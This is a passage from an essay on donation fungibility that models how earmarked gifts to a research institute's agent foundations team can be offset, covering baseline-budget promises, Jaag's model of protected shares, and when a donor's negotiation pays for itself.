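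Other funders could also change the result. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a grantmaker would otherwise have covered the specialist's costs, and that the donor values the grantmaker's next project at 20 cents per dollar. The gift to the specialist is then worth about $274,000, less than an ordinary earmark at the institute. If the institute's team may depend on the same grantmaker, gifts to it would also be worth less.

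### What a promise not to cut can miss

The table assumes the promised increase is fairly reliable, but a badly worded promise can be almost worthless. Suppose the institute spent $900,000 of its own money on agent foundations this year and had planned to spend $1.2 million next year. It promises not to spend less than it did this year. When the $500,000 arrives, it cancels the planned increase, and the team gets $1.4 million. The institute has kept its promise, but the gift has added only $200,000, less than the $300,000 the donor could expect from an ordinary earmark in the base case.

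The promise should therefore refer to the budget the institute would have adopted without the gift, as Rethink Priorities' offer does for the current year.

Even a well-worded promise can leave a program worse off when other donors have promises too, like the parks in the earlier example of a city with one donor for libraries and another for parks. Jaag works out exactly when this happens. The public authority in this model has a fixed budget for two or more services with donors and a category for everything else, and it sets its original spending before the gifts arrive. A legislature or a funding agreement can then limit how much of each gift the authority offsets. If *q* is the authority's original spending on a service, *w* is the gift and *s* is the protected share of the gift, from 0 to 1, the rule is:

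total spending on the service ≥ *q* + *sw*

When *s* is 1, this is a full promise not to cut, which Jaag calls "baseline additionality." A stricter standard, "portfolio preservation," requires that the service get at least *p*, the amount it would get if the authority pooled all the gifts with its own money and divided the total freely.

Jaag proves that if *q* + *w* is less than *p* for some service, every rule of this kind that changes the budget leaves that service with less than *p*, even if the rule fully protects the service's own funding. To change the budget, a rule has to force more money into another service than the authority would choose, which leaves less for the rest. The service's guarantee covers only *q* + *w*, so it can't prevent the loss.

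Jaag's example has a budget of 30, which the authority divides equally:

| | Service A | Service B | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gifts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gifts | 5 | 1 | – |
| Authority divides everything freely | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Most that a rule can guarantee | 15 | 11 | – |
| 60 percent protection for A, full protection for B | 13 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

B gets 11.5 instead of 12 even though its donor has full protection. If B's donor gives 4 instead of 1, each category gets 13 under free division, and rules can guarantee up to 15 for A and 14 for B. The authority can then expand at least one service without shrinking the other, by spending less on everything else. In general, when benefits are logarithmic, this is possible only if each service's share of the gifts is at least its share of the authority's ordinary budget.

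Suppose the institute spends $3.6 million on interpretability, and another donor gives $3 million for that program. The agent foundations donor's $500,000 is then a seventh of the gifts, while agent foundations normally gets 20 percent of the budget. If the institute fully offset both gifts, agent foundations would get 20 percent of the $9.5 million total, or $1.9 million. If it promised both donors not to cut its own spending on their programs, agent foundations would get $1.7 million.

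The agent foundations donor should still keep the promise. Without it, interpretability would take $6.6 million under its own donor's promise, and the institute would divide the other $2.9 million equally between agent foundations and everything else, leaving agent foundations with $1.45 million. Once another large donor has a promise, the smaller donor needs one too, even though it can't restore what agent foundations would have received if the institute had divided all the money freely.

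This result applies only partly to a nonprofit. If the agent foundations donor is the only one with a promise, the problem disappears, because in Jaag's model a lone guarantee that changes the budget always raises spending on that donor's service. The problem is also smaller at an organization that doesn't fully offset gifts. With *k* at 0.5 and no promises, agent foundations would get $1.8 million, so the two promises together would cost it $100,000 instead of $200,000.

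Jaag also assumes that the authority's budget stays fixed, the gifts don't change, and somebody can enforce the rule. A nonprofit can raise more money, and it usually writes the baseline budget itself. But it can also promise to add some of its own money, which Jaag's rules exclude. If the institute agreed to put another $200,000 into agent foundations, the team would get the full $1.9 million. A donor could reasonably ask for this when a much larger gift is arriving for another program.

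### When a gift is too small to bargain over

All this may be too much trouble for a small donation. An organization that negotiated its budget with every donor would have little time for research, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the gift. Mowshowitz advises small donors to do only as much checking as is worth their time.

The size at which bargaining pays depends on how much offset it prevents. On the base-case assumptions, each dollar given under a promised increase is worth about 94 cents to the donor, compared with 68 cents for an ordinary earmark. But the $20,000 negotiation has to come out of the gift:

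| *k* without a promise | Gift at which a $20,000 negotiation breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About $73,000 |
| 0.25 | About $195,000 |
| 0.15 | About $585,000 |

At *k* = 0.15, even the $500,000 donor shouldn't negotiate. The threshold also rises if the donor likes the institute's other work.

An email costs much less than a formal agreement. The donor only has to ask whether the team's budget will rise by the size of the gift, and what the budget would have been without it. Suppose an hour of emailing costs $300 and lowers *k* from 0.5 to 0.3, because the director now knows that the donor will compare the budgets. The emails then pay for themselves on a gift of about $2,300.

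Organizations could also adopt a public policy of honoring earmarks, so that donors wouldn't have to negotiate separately. Bilodeau and Slivinski find that charities tend to specialize, and that those that diversify collect less. But a charity with no rivals can avoid that loss by committing to honor donors' designations. The commitment has to be credible, because once the charity has the money, it would rather divide it differently. An institute could publish how much flexible money it plans to give each team in December and report any changes a year later. Donors of $5,000 could then rely on the same promise as donors of $500,000.

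If the institute has no such policy, a donor with $5,000 who doubts its other work can give instead to a specialist group that needs the money. If the institute's team is clearly better, an earmark and a short email are probably enough.
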